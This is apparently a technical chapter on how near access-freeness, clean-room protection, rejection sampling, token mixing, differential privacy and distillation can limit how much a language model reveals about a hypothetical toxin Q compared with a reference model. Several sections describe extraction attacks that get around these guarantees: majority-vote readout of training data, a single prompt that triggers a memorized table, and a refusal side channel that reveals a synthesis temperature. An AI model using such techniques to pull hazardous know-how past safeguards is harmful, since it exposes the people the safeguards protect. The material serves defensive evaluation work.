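In the invented case, the candidate passed if its success rate was at most one percentage point above the reference's. That figure was arbitrary, and a developer needs a way to choose one that limits harm. The most developed method comes from copyright, where near access-freeness measures the permitted difference in bits. The theorems below are about copyrighted works, so applying them to hazardous knowledge is an adaptation.

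### The definition and its event bound

Let C(y|x) be the probability that the candidate responds to prompt x with output y, and R(y|x) the same probability for the reference. The candidate is k-near access-free if, for every prompt x,

max over y of log₂( C(y|x) / R(y|x) ) ≤ k.

If the candidate stays within k bits of the reference, no output, meaning a whole answer, is more than 2^k times as likely under the candidate as under the reference. In copyright, the candidate must stay within k bits of a separate reference for each protected work. *Anchored Decoding* (2026), which applies this definition to language models, sets one budget for the entire sequence of tokens.

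People usually care about a set of outputs, such as every text that is similar to a certain poem. Vyas and colleagues prove that the same factor applies to any such set E:

C(E|x) ≤ 2^k × R(E|x).

By definition, C(y|x) ≤ 2^k × R(y|x) for each output y. Summing these inequalities over all outputs in E proves the result.

A second version of the definition replaces the maximum with an average, known as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It takes the average of log₂( C(y|x) / R(y|x) ) over outputs drawn from the candidate. Some outputs can then exceed k by a lot if others are far enough below it. To get an event bound anyway, Vyas and colleagues add a condition: the logarithm must stay within a fraction γ of its average, except with probability δ. The bound becomes

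C(E|x) ≤ 2^((1+γ)k) × R(E|x) + δ.

The first term covers the outputs in E for which the logarithm is close to its average. The remaining outputs have a total probability of at most δ, which can be the larger term. If k is 10, γ is 0.2 and δ is 0.01, a text that the reference reproduces with probability 10^−12 could still appear in about 1 percent of the candidate's answers.

Without the extra condition, the averaged version is much weaker. *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?* (Vijayavallabh, 2026) gives a formula for the highest probability that an event can reach under either version. Suppose the reference gives a working method for the toxin Q in 3 percent of its answers. A tolerance of one bit allows the candidate to do so in up to 6 percent of its answers under the maximum version, and in up to about 38 percent under the averaged version. At 38 percent, working answers are almost 13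 times as likely as in the reference, which is a difference of 3.67 bits. The other answers are 0.65 bits below the reference, so the average, weighted by how often the candidate gives each kind of answer, is one bit. A developer who reports a tolerance therefore has to say which version it refers to, and for hazardous knowledge it should be the maximum.

### Long texts and know-how

The event bound multiplies the reference's probability by a factor, so it only helps if that probability is small, as it is for a long copyrighted text. If the reference reproduces the text with probability 10^−12, a limit of ten bits caps the model's probability at 1,024 times that, or about 10^−9.

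Vyas and colleagues expect the chance of an accidental copy to shrink exponentially with the length of the work, so even a large k can be acceptable. In their experiment with small images, k was about 501 bits. But they estimate that a model without access to a particular image would generate it with probability around 2^−7680, so the candidate's probability would still be below 2^−7000. This estimate covers only exact copies.

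Know-how is different because a working method for Q can be written in a huge number of ways, and all of them count. Each wording may be extremely unlikely under the reference, but together they can make up 3 percent of its answers. A limit of one bit then allows the model to give a working method in up to 6 percent of its answers, and a limit of ten bits doesn't restrict how often it gives one.

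Vijayavallabh proves that a tolerance stops limiting an event's probability at exactly log₂(1/r) bits, where r is the event's probability under the reference. This quantity is called the event's surprisal. The threshold is the same for the maximum and averaged versions.

| Reference's probability | Most that 1 bit allows | Most that 5 bits allow | Most that 10 bits allow | No limit from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
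| 10^−12 | 2 × 10^−12 | 3 × 10^−11 | 10^−9 | 39.9 bits |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 3.2% | 100% | 10.0 bits |
| 3% | 6% | 96% | 100% | 5.1 bits |
| 20% | 40% | 100% | 100% | 2.3 bits |

Ordinary facts often fall in the lower rows. Vijayavallabh checked a tolerance of six bits against the correct answers to a set of trivia questions. For 35.4 percent of the questions, the reference gave the correct answer a probability of at least 1 in 64, so a six-bit tolerance did not limit how probable the model could make that answer. The temperature of the last step in making Q could easily be a fact of this kind.

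Small leaks are also more acceptable for copyright than for security. Vyas and colleagues point out that leaking a few bits is unlikely to infringe copyright, since the law does not protect words and short phrases, but could seriously violate someone's privacy. Hazardous knowledge is closer to privacy. If a chemist has narrowed the temperature down to eight equally likely values, three bits are enough to identify the right one.

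A developer can choose the tolerance k by starting from the highest success rate they are willing to accept. k must be below log₂(acceptable rate / reference's rate). If the reference succeeds 3 percent of the time and the candidate has to stay under 5 percent, k must be below log₂(5/3), or about 0.74. This limit depends heavily on an accurate estimate of the reference's rate. If the true rate is 4 percent, k must be below 0.32, and if it is 5 percent or more, even k = 0 is too high.

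The earlier definition for language models limited the difference in probability, ε, instead of the factor. If the reference reproduces a text 3 percent of the time, a limit of two percentage points and a limit of 0.74 bits (a factor of about 1.67) both allow the candidate 5 percent. If the reference reproduces it with probability 10^−12, two percentage points would let the candidate do so 20 billion times as often. If the reference reproduces it 40 percent of the time, 0.74 bits would let the candidate reach 67 percent, while two points would hold it to 42. Requiring both limits seems sensible, because the factor is stricter for rare events and the difference is stricter for common ones.

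Either limit should apply only to outputs that the judge counts as knowledge about Q. Suppose the candidate responds to a question with the same refusal 90 percent of the time, and the reference, a base model, would write those exact words once in a billion answers. The full definition of near access-freeness would then require a tolerance of almost 30 bits to permit the refusal, and a tolerance that large would also permit the candidate to explain how to make Q.

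A developer cannot always get the tolerance they want. *Randomization Techniques to Mitigate the Risk of Copyright Infringement* (2024) examines an algorithm that rejects answers above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold reduced the final tolerance only up to a point, because the tolerance also depends on how much the underlying safe models differ from each other.

Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2023) object to near access-freeness in *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, arguing that copyright law does not work by this kind of comparison. People who copied a work cannot defend themselves by saying they would otherwise have copied it from somewhere else. Cohen agrees, and concludes that any protection near access-freeness offers comes from making similar outputs unlikely. The same is true of hazardous knowledge, since instructions for poisoning someone are just as dangerous if the reference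 would also have provided them. A developer should therefore publish both the tolerance and the success rate it allows, such as 5 percent.

### How tolerances add up

Language models generate answers one token at a time, and some methods limit the difference for each token, so the limits add up over the answer. Vyas and colleagues measured an average difference of 0.228 bits per token for a model with 350 million parameters, or about 46 bits for a typical answer of 200 tokens. This is small compared with the roughly 645 bits of surprisal in a typical text of that length, so it still protects long texts. But it is far more than the 5.1 bits at which a tolerance stops limiting a task that the reference model completes 3 percent of the time.

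Even long texts can lose their protection if the limit per token is too high. *Anchored Decoding* uses a budget of about 4.3 bits per token, or 866 bits for 200 tokens. Vijayavallabh tested 758 protected passages and found that this budget exceeded the surprisal of every one, so it gave no guarantee for any of them. The method did work at stricter settings, and in these experiments it reproduced protected passages only when the budget was too large to rule them out.

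Tolerances also add up over a conversation. If each of 20 answers is within half a bit of the reference, the whole conversation is within ten bits, which is a factor of 1,024. The candidate can reach this factor when success depends on every answer. For example, if the reference gets each step of a 20-step procedure right with probability 50 percent, it gets the whole procedure right in about one conversation in a million. A candidate that is half a bit more likely to get each step right has a probability of about 71 percent per step, and gets the whole procedure right in about one conversation in a thousand.

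The increase is much smaller if the adversary needs only one good answer and can recognize it. Over 20 independent attempts at a task with a 3 percent success rate, the reference succeeds at least once in 46 percent of cases. With half a bit per attempt, the candidate does so in 58 percent. But a general guarantee must cover the worst case. To keep a conversation of 20 answers within 0.74 bits, each answer must stay within 0.037 bits, so the candidate can make any output at most about 2.6 percent more likely than the reference does.

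A tolerance per answer means little without a limit on the number of answers. Vijayavallabh calculates that at six bits per answer, 38 answers nearly use up the 231 bits of surprisal in a typical protected passage of 50 tokens. If people can pool their transcripts, the limit has to apply to everyone's answers combined. Vijayavallabh considers such a strict cap necessary only when an untrusted component chooses the answers, and doubts that many public services would accept it.

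The same thing happens over successive releases if a developer compares each model with the one before. If each of five releases is within one bit of the last, the fifth can differ from the original reference by a factor of 2^5 = 32, enough to raise a success rate from 3 to 96 percent. With the averaged version, two releases can raise the rate from 3 to 38 percent and then to about 94 percent. The second model is one bit from the first on average but 4.4 bits from the original reference, because averaged tolerances do not add up when the reference changes. This is a mathematical reason to keep the reference fixed, in addition to the "boiling frog" problem with rising baselines.

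### Models that satisfy the definition and still leak

Cohen shows how badly these limits can fail, using a model that is close to pure noise. The reference model answers every prompt with random bits, so it cannot contain anything about the training data, while the candidate model's answers depend on the tolerance.

Suppose k is 10. When the prompt is a number, the candidate prints the ten bits of the training data that start at that position. The reference would print the same ten bits with probability 1/1,024, so the candidate differs from it by exactly ten bits, the most that k allows. A user can read out the entire dataset by asking for positions 1, 11, 21 and so on.

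A tolerance below one bit only slows this down. The candidate then answers with a single bit that is slightly more likely to be right than wrong. If k is 0.1, the correct bit appears with a probability of 53.6 percent instead of 50. One answer reveals almost nothing, but the user can repeat the prompt and take the majority answer. By a standard statistical bound, about 4,500 repetitions are enough to reduce the chance of error for each bit to 1 in 100,000. The user could recover 1,000 bits with about 4.5 million prompts, with at least a 99 percent chance that all of them are correct.

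Cohen notes that the construction also works with references more realistic than a model that prints random bits. The candidate could write normal text and hide each bit in a slight preference for some answers over others. Limiting the number of prompts helps, since it takes 4.5 million prompts to recover about 125 characters of text in this example, but near access-freeness sets no such limit.

The second counterexample needs only one prompt. It uses Vyas and colleagues' algorithm for combining two models trained on separate halves of the data. For each possible output, the algorithm takes the lower of the two models' probabilities, then scales up these values so they sum to one. If only one model has memorized a text, the other model's low probability is supposed to keep the text's combined probability low.

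Cohen, building on an observation by Thomas Steinke, gives both models the hidden table from an earlier section, which lists training documents under descriptions of their ideas. Suppose a user types the description of a text in the first half of the data, and no other document matches it.

1. The first model finds the text in its table and prints it with probability 1. Every other output has probability 0.
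2. The second model finds nothing in its table and answers normally. It would print this text with a probability of, say, 10^−12.
3. The lower of the two probabilities is 10^−12 for the text and 0 for everything else.
4. The algorithm scales these up until they add up to one, so the text now has probability 1.

The combined model prints the protected text word for word. In one of Cohen's examples, a short description of the advice in the children's book *Oh, the Places You'll Go!* could produce the whole book.

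This is consistent with the original theorem, which gives each prompt its own tolerance k, depending on how much the two models' answers overlap. Here the overlap is only 10^−12, so k is 39.9 bits. The event bound is then 10^−12 × 2^39.9, or about 1, which allows the model to print the text every time.

The average tolerance can be low even when such prompts exist. The figure of 0.228 bits per token, for example, is an average over random pieces of training text. For hazardous knowledge, the prompts that matter are specific questions about Q, and those are likely to be where a model that has seen the documents differs most from one that has not. A developer should therefore report the highest tolerance found on questions about the domain, although a search can miss a worse prompt.

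An experiment by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi, which Cohen discusses, suggests that the problem can arise in practice. They attacked image generators protected by a similar algorithm. When prompted with a copyrighted image's original caption, the model produced an infringing copy 0.40 percent of the time. Repeating the prompt and keeping the closest result raised this to 13.64 percent. With optimized prompts, the corresponding rates were 8.52 and 77.36 percent. However, their version kept a fixed share of the outputs instead of applying a fixed threshold, so the original theorem does not directly cover it.

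### Clean-room protection

Cohen's replacement sets a limit on what the user ends up with after any number of prompts. The idea comes from clean-room design, in which engineers build a compatible product from a description of what the original does, without seeing the original.

Each protected work has a clean room, a hypothetical setting in which the developer trained the model without that work or anything that stems from it. A user is β-blameless if, in every such clean room, they have a probability of at most β of producing something similar to the missing work or to any other protected work that the training data gives no access to. This must hold whatever auxiliary information they have. A training procedure is (κ, β)-clean if every β-blameless user has a probability of at most κ of copying any protected work when using the real model.

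Users who are unlikely to copy when using the reference model must also be unlikely to copy when using the candidate. Someone writing a wedding toast might accept a κ of one in ten, while a best-selling novelist might want one in a billion and would need a much lower β. Cohen conjectures that a careful user can achieve a β of about 10^−6 or 10^−9, but admits that nobody, not even the user, can check this.

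This definition handles both of the failures above. If someone reads out the noise model's training data bit by bit, the same prompts would not give them the missing document in the clean room, so their copying counts against the model. Cohen proves that no training procedure with this kind of flaw can be clean, assuming that people can express the same ideas in enough ways that differ sufficiently. Differentially private training does provide clean-room protection if the dataset contains at most one item derived from each protected work.

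For hazardous knowledge, the equivalent requirement is that any adversary whose chance of success is at most β with the reference must have a chance of at most κ with the candidate. For example, β could be 1 percent and κ 3 percent. These success rates cover the whole attack, so testers don't have to add up tolerances for separate answers. They are also easier to measure than a writer's blamelessness, because testers can run the same automated attack many times with each model and count how often it works.

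The idea of blamelessness does not carry over from copyright. There, it separates users who copy by accident from those who cause the copying themselves, and a user whose probability exceeds β loses the protection. An adversary who wants to make Q is at fault, but the definition still has to protect the people Q might harm.

Exempting users above β would therefore be a serious mistake. Suppose a skilled chemist succeeds 2 percent of the time with the reference. With β at 1 percent, the definition does not cover this chemist, so the candidate could raise their success rate to 100 percent and still pass. The limit has to apply at every skill level. One way to do this is to set κ two percentage points above β and require the definition to hold for every value of β. This gives the same-adversary comparison from an earlier section, with a tolerance of two percentage points.

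The condition on auxiliary information also has to change. Cohen can require users to be blameless whatever they know, because someone who owns a book can still choose not to copy it. But an adversary whose notes contain the method for Q will use it, so a definition limited to adversaries who would fail even with such notes would cover almost no one who poses a threat. Testers should instead measure the success rate separately for each set of notes, under the earlier rule that the notes must not contain the answer.

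A careful writer can lower β, while an adversary tries to raise it with more prompts, better tools and more time. A developer therefore has to state β and κ for an adversary with specified resources. For example, the developer might claim that an automated attack with undergraduate chemistry textbooks and 1,000 prompts succeeds in at most 3 percent of runs with the reference and at most 5 percent with the candidate. The developer would need separate figures for someone with 100,000 prompts or a doctorate in chemistry.

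## Building a model that stays close to its reference

Retraining without the domain's documents produces a model that matches the reference exactly, but it requires a full training run. Other methods need less computation. Some leave the hazardous knowledge in a model on the developer's server and control which answers people receive, so their guarantees cover the answers but not the weights. Others, differentially private training and distillation, change the weights, so their protection can still hold if the developer publishes the model.

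### Combining two models trained on separate data

Vyas and colleagues' algorithm combines two models trained on separate halves of the data. For every possible output, it takes the lower of the two models' probabilities, then divides each of these minimums by their sum, Z.

In their example, each half of the data contains one protected text. Each model prints the protected text from its own half 50 percent of the time, and otherwise writes ordinary text in the same way as the other model.

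| Output | First model | Second model | Lower of the two | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First protected text | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Second protected text | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| All ordinary texts | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The combined model never prints either protected text. Each ordinary text becomes twice as likely as before, so the combined model is within one bit of both original models. For each protected text, the reference is the model trained on the other half.

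The same reasoning gives the tolerance in general. The lower of two probabilities is at most equal to either one, so after the division no output is more than 1/Z times as likely as under either model. The tolerance k is therefore at most log₂(1/Z). Z measures how much the two models overlap, and it equals 1 − TV. Here TV is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the models' probabilities over all outputs. This gives

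k ≤ log₂( 1 / (1 − TV) ).

In the example, TV is 0.5 and k is one bit. If TV is 0.9, k is 3.3 bits, and if TV is 0.999, k is 10 bits.

A second version takes the geometric mean of the two probabilities, which is the square root of their product, and rescales the results. In the example, it produces the same combined model. But its guarantee limits only the average difference, so it is too weak for know-how.

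Training two models on half the data each takes about as much computation as training one model on all of it, but the developer has to run both for every answer. Computing Z for whole answers would also require summing probabilities over every possible text. Vyas and colleagues therefore combined the models one token at a time in their language experiment, so the tolerances for each token add up over the answer.

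Vyas and colleagues trained pairs of models on separate halves of a collection of web text. The combined model predicted text slightly better than either original. For models with 350 million parameters, the prediction error (cross-entropy loss) fell from 3.2 to 3.16 when the combination used the lower of the two models' probabilities, and to 3.13 when it used their geometric mean. Each original was trained on only half the data, so this comparison does not measure how much splitting the data worsened predictions. The average tolerance per token was 0.508 bits for models with 125 million parameters and 0.228 bits for those with 350 million. Larger models may therefore be easier to combine, though the researchers say this needs testing at larger sizes.

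The method fails if both halves contain the hazardous knowledge. Suppose each half includes documents about the toxin Q, and the two models are identical, each giving a working method for making Q in 6 percent of its answers. The overlap is then complete and k is zero, the best possible result, but the combined model also gives a working method 6 percent of the time. The theorem still holds, but it only guarantees that the combined model stays close to a model that can explain how to make Q.

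Vyas and colleagues extend the method to works that appear in up to m documents. They split the data into m + 1 parts, so at least one part lacks the work, then train a model on each part and take the lowest probability that any of the models assigns. If 1,000 documents explain how to make Q, the developer would need 1,001 models, each trained on about a thousandth of the data. The developer would also need a reliable count of those documents.

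If all the documents about Q are in one half, the model trained on the other half is already domain-ablated, so combining the two models is more useful when there are two hazardous domains. If one half has all the documents about Q and the other has all those about a second toxin, the combined model suppresses both. Publishing the two models separately, as in an earlier example, would give people access to information about both toxins.

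### Rejecting answers that are too far from the reference

Vyas and colleagues' second algorithm, CP-k, can use a model trained on all the data. The developer sets a threshold of k bits and answers each prompt as follows.

1. Draw an answer from the full model.
2. Calculate how likely this answer is under the full model and under each reference.
3. If it is more than 2^k times as likely under the full model as under any one of the references, discard it and return to step 1.
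4. Otherwise, give the answer to the user.

Discarding some answers makes the others more likely. If a fraction a of the answers passes, each passing answer becomes 1/a times as likely, so a threshold of k bits gives a final tolerance of k + log₂(1/a) bits. With a threshold of five bits, if half the answers pass, the tolerance is six bits and the model needs an average of two attempts. If only one in eight passes, the tolerance is eight bits and the model needs an average of eight attempts.

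A smoother variant can accept answers above the threshold, with a probability that falls the further they exceed it. If the developer sets k to zero and applies this variant to one of the two models, each trained on half the data, the result is exactly the combined model from the previous method.

In the image experiment, the two planted pictures made up about 2 percent of the training data, and a model trained on all the data reproduced both. With a threshold of 500 bits, the algorithm accepted 96.5 percent of the generated images, which added only 0.05 bits to the tolerance. None of 2,000 accepted images resembled either picture. The high threshold worked because the images fell into two clearly separate groups, with the copies far more likely under the full model than under the reference model trained without the copied picture.

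Answers about Q probably don't separate this clearly. In the previous section, a developer who wanted to keep the success rate below 5 percent needed a tolerance under 0.74 bits. Even with a threshold of zero, this requires at least 60 percent of the full model's answers to pass. Two language models rarely agree this closely on whole answers, since their answers may be phrased differently and the test doesn't distinguish a difference in phrasing from a difference in chemistry.

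The algorithm may also run forever, which Cohen notes can happen with the hidden table from earlier sections. The full model always prints the stored document, and one of the references almost never does, so the algorithm keeps discarding the same text. In practice, a developer would cap the number of attempts and return a refusal once the cap is reached.

But the adversary also sees refusals and delays, which can reveal what the discarded answers contained. Suppose a user asks whether the last step in making Q works at 52 °C, and it does. The full model answers "yes" 99 percent of the time, and the reference does so 30 percent of the time. "Yes" is therefore 1.7 bits more likely under the full model, so a system with a one-bit threshold rejects it. If the developer allows 20 attempts, the system rejects all of them and refuses about 82 percent of the time. For any wrong temperature, the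 full model answers "no" 99 percent of the time and the reference 70 percent, so "no" passes and the user gets an immediate answer. The user can find the right temperature by asking about each one and looking for the refusal.

Li, Shen and Kawaguchi's attack on image generators targeted a variant of this algorithm. Cohen suspects the attack worked because memorized images were likely enough to survive the filtering.

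### Mixing probabilities token by token

A developer can also adjust the probability of each token as the model writes, instead of discarding complete answers. *Submix* (2022) uses this approach to protect a private collection of texts. The developer fine-tunes copies of a public model on separate parts of the collection. For each new token, the system combines the copies' predictions with the public model's. According to *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023), a survey of the field, the system gives the public model more weight when the copies disagree. The survey also reports that, in tests with GPT-2, an early language model, the method gave better measured privacy than differentially private methods adapted to the same task.

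The reasoning is that if several copies agree, their prediction probably does not depend on any one person's text. This approach has the same weakness for hazardous knowledge as splitting the data in half. If several parts of the collection explain how to make Q, the copies agree on those instructions and the system lets them through.

Golatkar and colleagues do something similar for images. At each step of generating an image, their system combines the public model's changes with changes based on the retrieved private pictures. One version averages the two and another alternates between them. The system meets the near access-freeness definition in a single run. On a test of how well images match their prompts, the score rose from 81.4 for the public model alone to 83.17 with one retrieved picture.

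*Anchored Decoding* combines a large "risky" language model, which may have memorized protected text, with a small "safe" one trained only on openly licensed text. The developer sets a total budget for how far an answer may differ from the safe model.

1. It compares the two models' probabilities for the tokens in the prompt. If some are much more likely under the risky model, as in the opening of a famous novel, it subtracts a penalty from the budget.
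2. For each new token, it finds the probabilities closest to the risky model's that stay within the available part of the budget. The solution is always a weighted geometric mean of the two models' probabilities.
3. It draws a token, records how much of the budget this step used, and saves the rest for later tokens.

The average differences for successive tokens add up to the average difference for the whole answer, so the answer stays within the total budget. The penalty at the start is useful because copying tends to begin early.

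The main experiment combined Llama 3.1 70B with a safe model about one fortieth of its size. The researchers looked at settings that removed at least 75 percent of the difference between how much the large model and the safe model copied from novels. At the best of these settings, 53 percent of the claims in generated biographies were correct, and fluency was rated 4.02 out of 5 on average. The safe model alone scored 9 percent and 3.0. The best competing method, which takes the probabilities of common words from the small model, scored 44 percent and 3.77. The combined models took about 1.1 times as long to generate text as the large model alone.

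These results are good for copyright, which does not protect facts, but the method could fail on hazardous knowledge. Facts from the large model reached the output, as the researchers intended, and raised the share of correct claims from 9 to 53 percent. If the same happened with questions about Q, the system would reveal exactly what the safe model lacks.

A smaller budget helps, but even the strictest one in the experiments was too loose to limit some tasks. It allowed about 0.14 bits per token, or 29 bits for a 200-token answer, and a tolerance of 5.1 bits or more places no limit on a task that the reference completes 3 percent of the time.

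Saving unused budget creates another problem, because a single token can contain the dangerous part of an answer. In an earlier example, the candidate gave the correct temperature a probability of 45 percent and the reference gave it 1 percent. Raising the probability from 1 to 45 percent uses about two bits of budget. At the strictest setting, the system can save that much over 13 harmless tokens on which the models agree, and then print the temperature as often as the unprotected model would.

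Without saving, the same limit would keep the probability at about 8 percent. If the limit applied to the maximum difference instead of the average, the probability would be about 1.1 percent. *Anchored Decoding* tests both changes separately. A fixed limit per token gave a worse balance between copying and quality. Limiting the maximum improved fluency but reduced factual accuracy. For hazardous knowledge, a developer would probably have to accept both drawbacks.

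All the methods so far limit how likely each answer is, so the developer must not show users the probabilities. Suppose the reference assigns 5 percent to each of 20 temperatures. A tolerance of one bit allows the candidate to assign 10 percent to the correct one and about 4.7 percent to each of the others. One answer drawn from these probabilities is weak evidence of the correct temperature, but anyone who can see the probabilities can identify it.

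The developer also has to keep the models secret, because someone who steals the files can run the unprotected model without the reference or the filter.

### Differentially private training

Differentially private training usually adds noise. Leaving out one document then changes the probability of any set of possible models by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small constant δ. This limit applies to the weights, so it still holds after fine-tuning and any number of prompts.

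For a dataset with at most one item derived from each protected work, Cohen's theorem states how much clean-room protection such training provides. Let N be the number of protected works to which the dataset gives access, and β the probability that a user would copy in the clean room. The probability of copying with the real model is then at most

(e^ε × N + 1) × β + N × δ.

The proof bounds the probability of copying each work separately. Removing a work takes at most one item out of the dataset, so the probability of copying that work is at most e^ε × β + δ. Adding this up over all N works gives the whole formula except the extra β, which covers protected works that the dataset gives no access to.

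Cohen illustrates the theorem with ε = 5 and 200,000 works. The values of β printed in the February 2026 version do not follow from the formula. Since e^5 is about 148, the risk is about 30 million times β if δ is small enough to ignore.

| Risk the user accepts | β according to the theorem | β printed in the paper | Risk allowed by the printed β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion (a best-selling novelist) | 3.4 × 10^−17 | 10^−15 | 3 × 10^−8 |
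| 1 in 10 (someone writing a wedding toast) | 3.4 × 10^−9 | 10^−6 | No limit |

The correction makes the guarantee harder to use. When β is 10^−9, the lower of the two values that Cohen thinks a careful user can reach, the risk is about 3 percent, which is fine for the toast. At the higher value, 10^−6, the theorem gives no protection. The novelist would need a β about 30 million times smaller than 10^−9.

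Cohen considers the factor N far too pessimistic, because a user working on one idea is likely to copy only works with similar ideas. For example, a realistic picture of a bird will never look like the Cat in the Hat. Counting only the relevant works would improve the result, but it requires further assumptions about which works can resemble each other.

A single hazardous domain does not require adding up risks over thousands of works. However, as with certified removal, the factor e^ε applies again for each document that contains the knowledge. Suppose ε is 1 and an adversary succeeds 1 percent of the time with the reference. If one document explains how to make Q, the adversary's success rate with the candidate is at most about 2.7 percent. With two documents the bound is 7.4 percent, and with five it exceeds 100 percent, so there is no limit. These figures ignore δ.

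For the guarantee to limit the effect of 10,000 documents to an increase from 3 to 5 percent, ε would have to be about 0.00005. A model trained with that ε could also learn very little from any other 10,000 documents, because the method treats documents about paint the same as documents about Q.

Differentially private training therefore suits rare secrets better than widespread know-how. For example, a company could use it to fine-tune a public model on internal reports when just one report contains a dangerous detail. Cohen thinks fine-tuning is more promising than training a large model from scratch, partly because tens of thousands of items can be enough for good results. But the guarantee would cover only the company's reports, so anything the public model had already learned about Q would stay in the fine-tuned model.

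### Distilling an unlearned model into a new one

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) tested whether distilling a teacher that merely hides a capability can produce a student that lacks it.

They first showed that matching a reference's outputs is not enough when the adversary has the weights. They trained a model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion tokens of Korean, and a domain-ablated model on only the English. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English model's output probabilities on both languages, until the two models agreed almost perfectly.

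When the researchers fine-tuned the models on Korean text, the bilingual model trained to copy the English model's outputs learned Korean much faster than the English model did. A student that started from random weights and copied the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English model. An experiment on removing multiplication and division had the same result. The bilingual model's weights evidently still contained something useful for learning Korean that no longer appeared in its outputs.

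A developer who already has a domain-ablated model has little need for this procedure, so Lee and colleagues used an unlearned model instead of a domain-ablated one. They applied three common unlearning methods to the original model and distilled each unlearned model into a new, randomly initialized one. The distilled models resisted relearning much better than the unlearned models, in some cases almost as well as a model trained on filtered data.

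The result depends on the quality of the teacher. In the arithmetic experiment, one unlearning method produced a teacher with 80 percent accuracy on the skills to keep and 1.3 percent on those to remove. Another method produced a teacher with 62 percent and 6.8 percent, and that teacher's student was less resistant.

Training a new model from random weights takes a lot of computation, so Lee and colleagues also tried partly damaging the unlearned model. Their method, UNDO, shrinks all the weights, adds random noise and then repairs the model by distilling from the undamaged version. More damage makes relearning harder, but the repair then takes more computation. At the strongest settings in the language and arithmetic experiments, UNDO made the model as resistant to relearning as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80 percent of the computation needed for retraining. The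 developer had to label only 0.01 percent of the training data, whereas filtering requires a decision about every document.

The results were weaker in a more realistic test with Gemma-2-2B, a public model with 2 billion parameters, and WMDP's questions on biology and hacking. UNDO made relearning harder under seven kinds of fine-tuning attack. But the models scored 4.88 percent lower on average on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and some other methods balanced resistance and general ability about as well. Lee and colleagues suspect they trained the models too briefly, since they used only 0.015 percent as much text as the model's original training.

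These experiments support distillation but do not prove a guarantee, because they measured only how fast certain models relearned a subject under certain attacks. A better attack might recover more. The student can also learn whatever the teacher's probabilities still reveal. If the unlearned teacher gives 52 °C a probability of 45 percent, a student that copies it well will give it about the same probability.

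Even a teacher with a proven tolerance would not help much, because tolerances add up over the answers used for training. If the student learns from a million sampled answers, each within 0.037 bits of the reference, the total tolerance is 37,000 bits.

Proving that a distilled student reveals nothing beyond the reference model is easy only if the teacher is the reference itself. In that case, if neither the student's starting weights nor the distillation texts contain anything about the domain, a simulator with access to the reference can train the same student, so publishing the student's weights reveals nothing more. A developer could use this to make a smaller, cheaper version of a domain-ablated model, but someone still has to train the domain-ablated model first.

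## Testing a claim that a model matches its reference

Few of these methods come with a proof that covers a finished language model, so developers mostly have to support their claims with tests. In the most direct test, a tester receives the candidate and the reference unlabeled and in random order, and has to say which one is the candidate. Someone who can't tell them apart is right half the time. The tester's advantage is twice the distance between their success rate and 50 percent, so a tester who is right 60 percent of the time has an advantage of 0.2.

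### Computational unlearning

*Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* calls the standard in its version of this game "computational unlearning". A challenger takes the developer's role, and an adversary does the guessing.

1. The challenger describes the training method and the unlearning method to the adversary.
2. The adversary chooses a training set.
3. The challenger trains the original model on it and gives the adversary that model.
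4. The adversary picks the forget set from the training data.
5. The challenger applies the unlearning method to the original model, and separately trains a control model without the forget set.
6. The challenger tosses a coin to decide the order and hands over the two models, either as weights or as systems that the adversary can only query.
7. The adversary says which model is the unlearned one.

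An unlearning method passes if every efficient adversary's chance of being right is at most negligibly above one half.

The researchers played this game with ResNet-18, a small image classifier, and CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes. They tested four unlearning methods and gave the adversary two scores. One was the membership score from an earlier section, which estimates whether an image was in the training set. The other measures how far a model's predictions diverge from the original model's on each image in the forget set, after the adversary adds a little noise to the image. Unlearned models usually stayed much closer to the original than control models did, probably because unlearning starts from the original's weights, while retraining starts from scratch.

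Each setting had 128 trials, each with a different random forget set. The adversary was right more than 60 percent of the time at every forget-set size, and its success rate rose as the forget set grew. When the forget set was a whole class of 5,000 images, the adversary was right every time with either score.

It was also right every time in trials that removed 1,000 images with certified deep unlearning, which extends certified removal to neural networks. The researchers varied this method's noise level from 0.00001 to 0.1. The unlearned model was too close to the original at low noise and too far from it at high noise. The two models' scores should cross at a noise level between 0.001 and 0.01, where an adversary would need a different score.

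A certified method can fail this completely because its certificate only limits how far the unlearned model may be from the control. Within that limit, the unlearned model can still be consistently closer to the original than the control is, and an adversary who has the original can measure this.

### Why a deterministic method cannot pass

The paper also proves that no deterministic unlearning method can pass the game if training is random. A deterministic method always produces the same result from the same model and forget set. Neural network training normally uses random starting weights and a random order of examples, so two runs produce different models.

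In the proof, the adversary runs the unlearning method itself, since it has the original model, the forget set and a description of the method. Its result is identical to one of the two models, which must be the unlearned one. This fails only if retraining happens to produce exactly the same model, which is extremely unlikely for a network with millions of weights.

The theorem does not apply to a nearest-neighbor classifier, which stores its training examples and labels a new image by looking up the most similar ones. Its training is not random, and deleting stored examples gives exactly the model that retraining without them would give.

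Adding randomness is necessary for neural networks, but it is not enough. One of the four methods tested trains the model to imitate a randomly initialized network on the forget set. Its results are random, but the adversary still identified them.

If the developer keeps the original model secret, the adversary has nothing to run the unlearning method on, and the proof no longer works. The adversary also can't compute the score that compares predictions with the original's, though it can still compute the membership score, which requires only the two models and the data. The paper suggests that certified removal with a tight enough bound may then be a workable alternative.

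The definition for hazardous knowledge already withholds the original model from the adversary, so the theorem does not rule out deterministic methods there.

Another result in the paper shows how strict it is to require a negligible advantage. Suppose a developer adds differentially private noise to every answer and "unlearns" by returning the original model unchanged. Because the adversary may choose any forget set, including the entire training set, the model would have to be indistinguishable from an untrained one. Achieving this takes so much noise that the model becomes useless. The paper mentions allowing a fixed, non-negligible advantage as a possible relaxation, and a definition for language models needs that relaxation in any case.

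### What a difference between the models means

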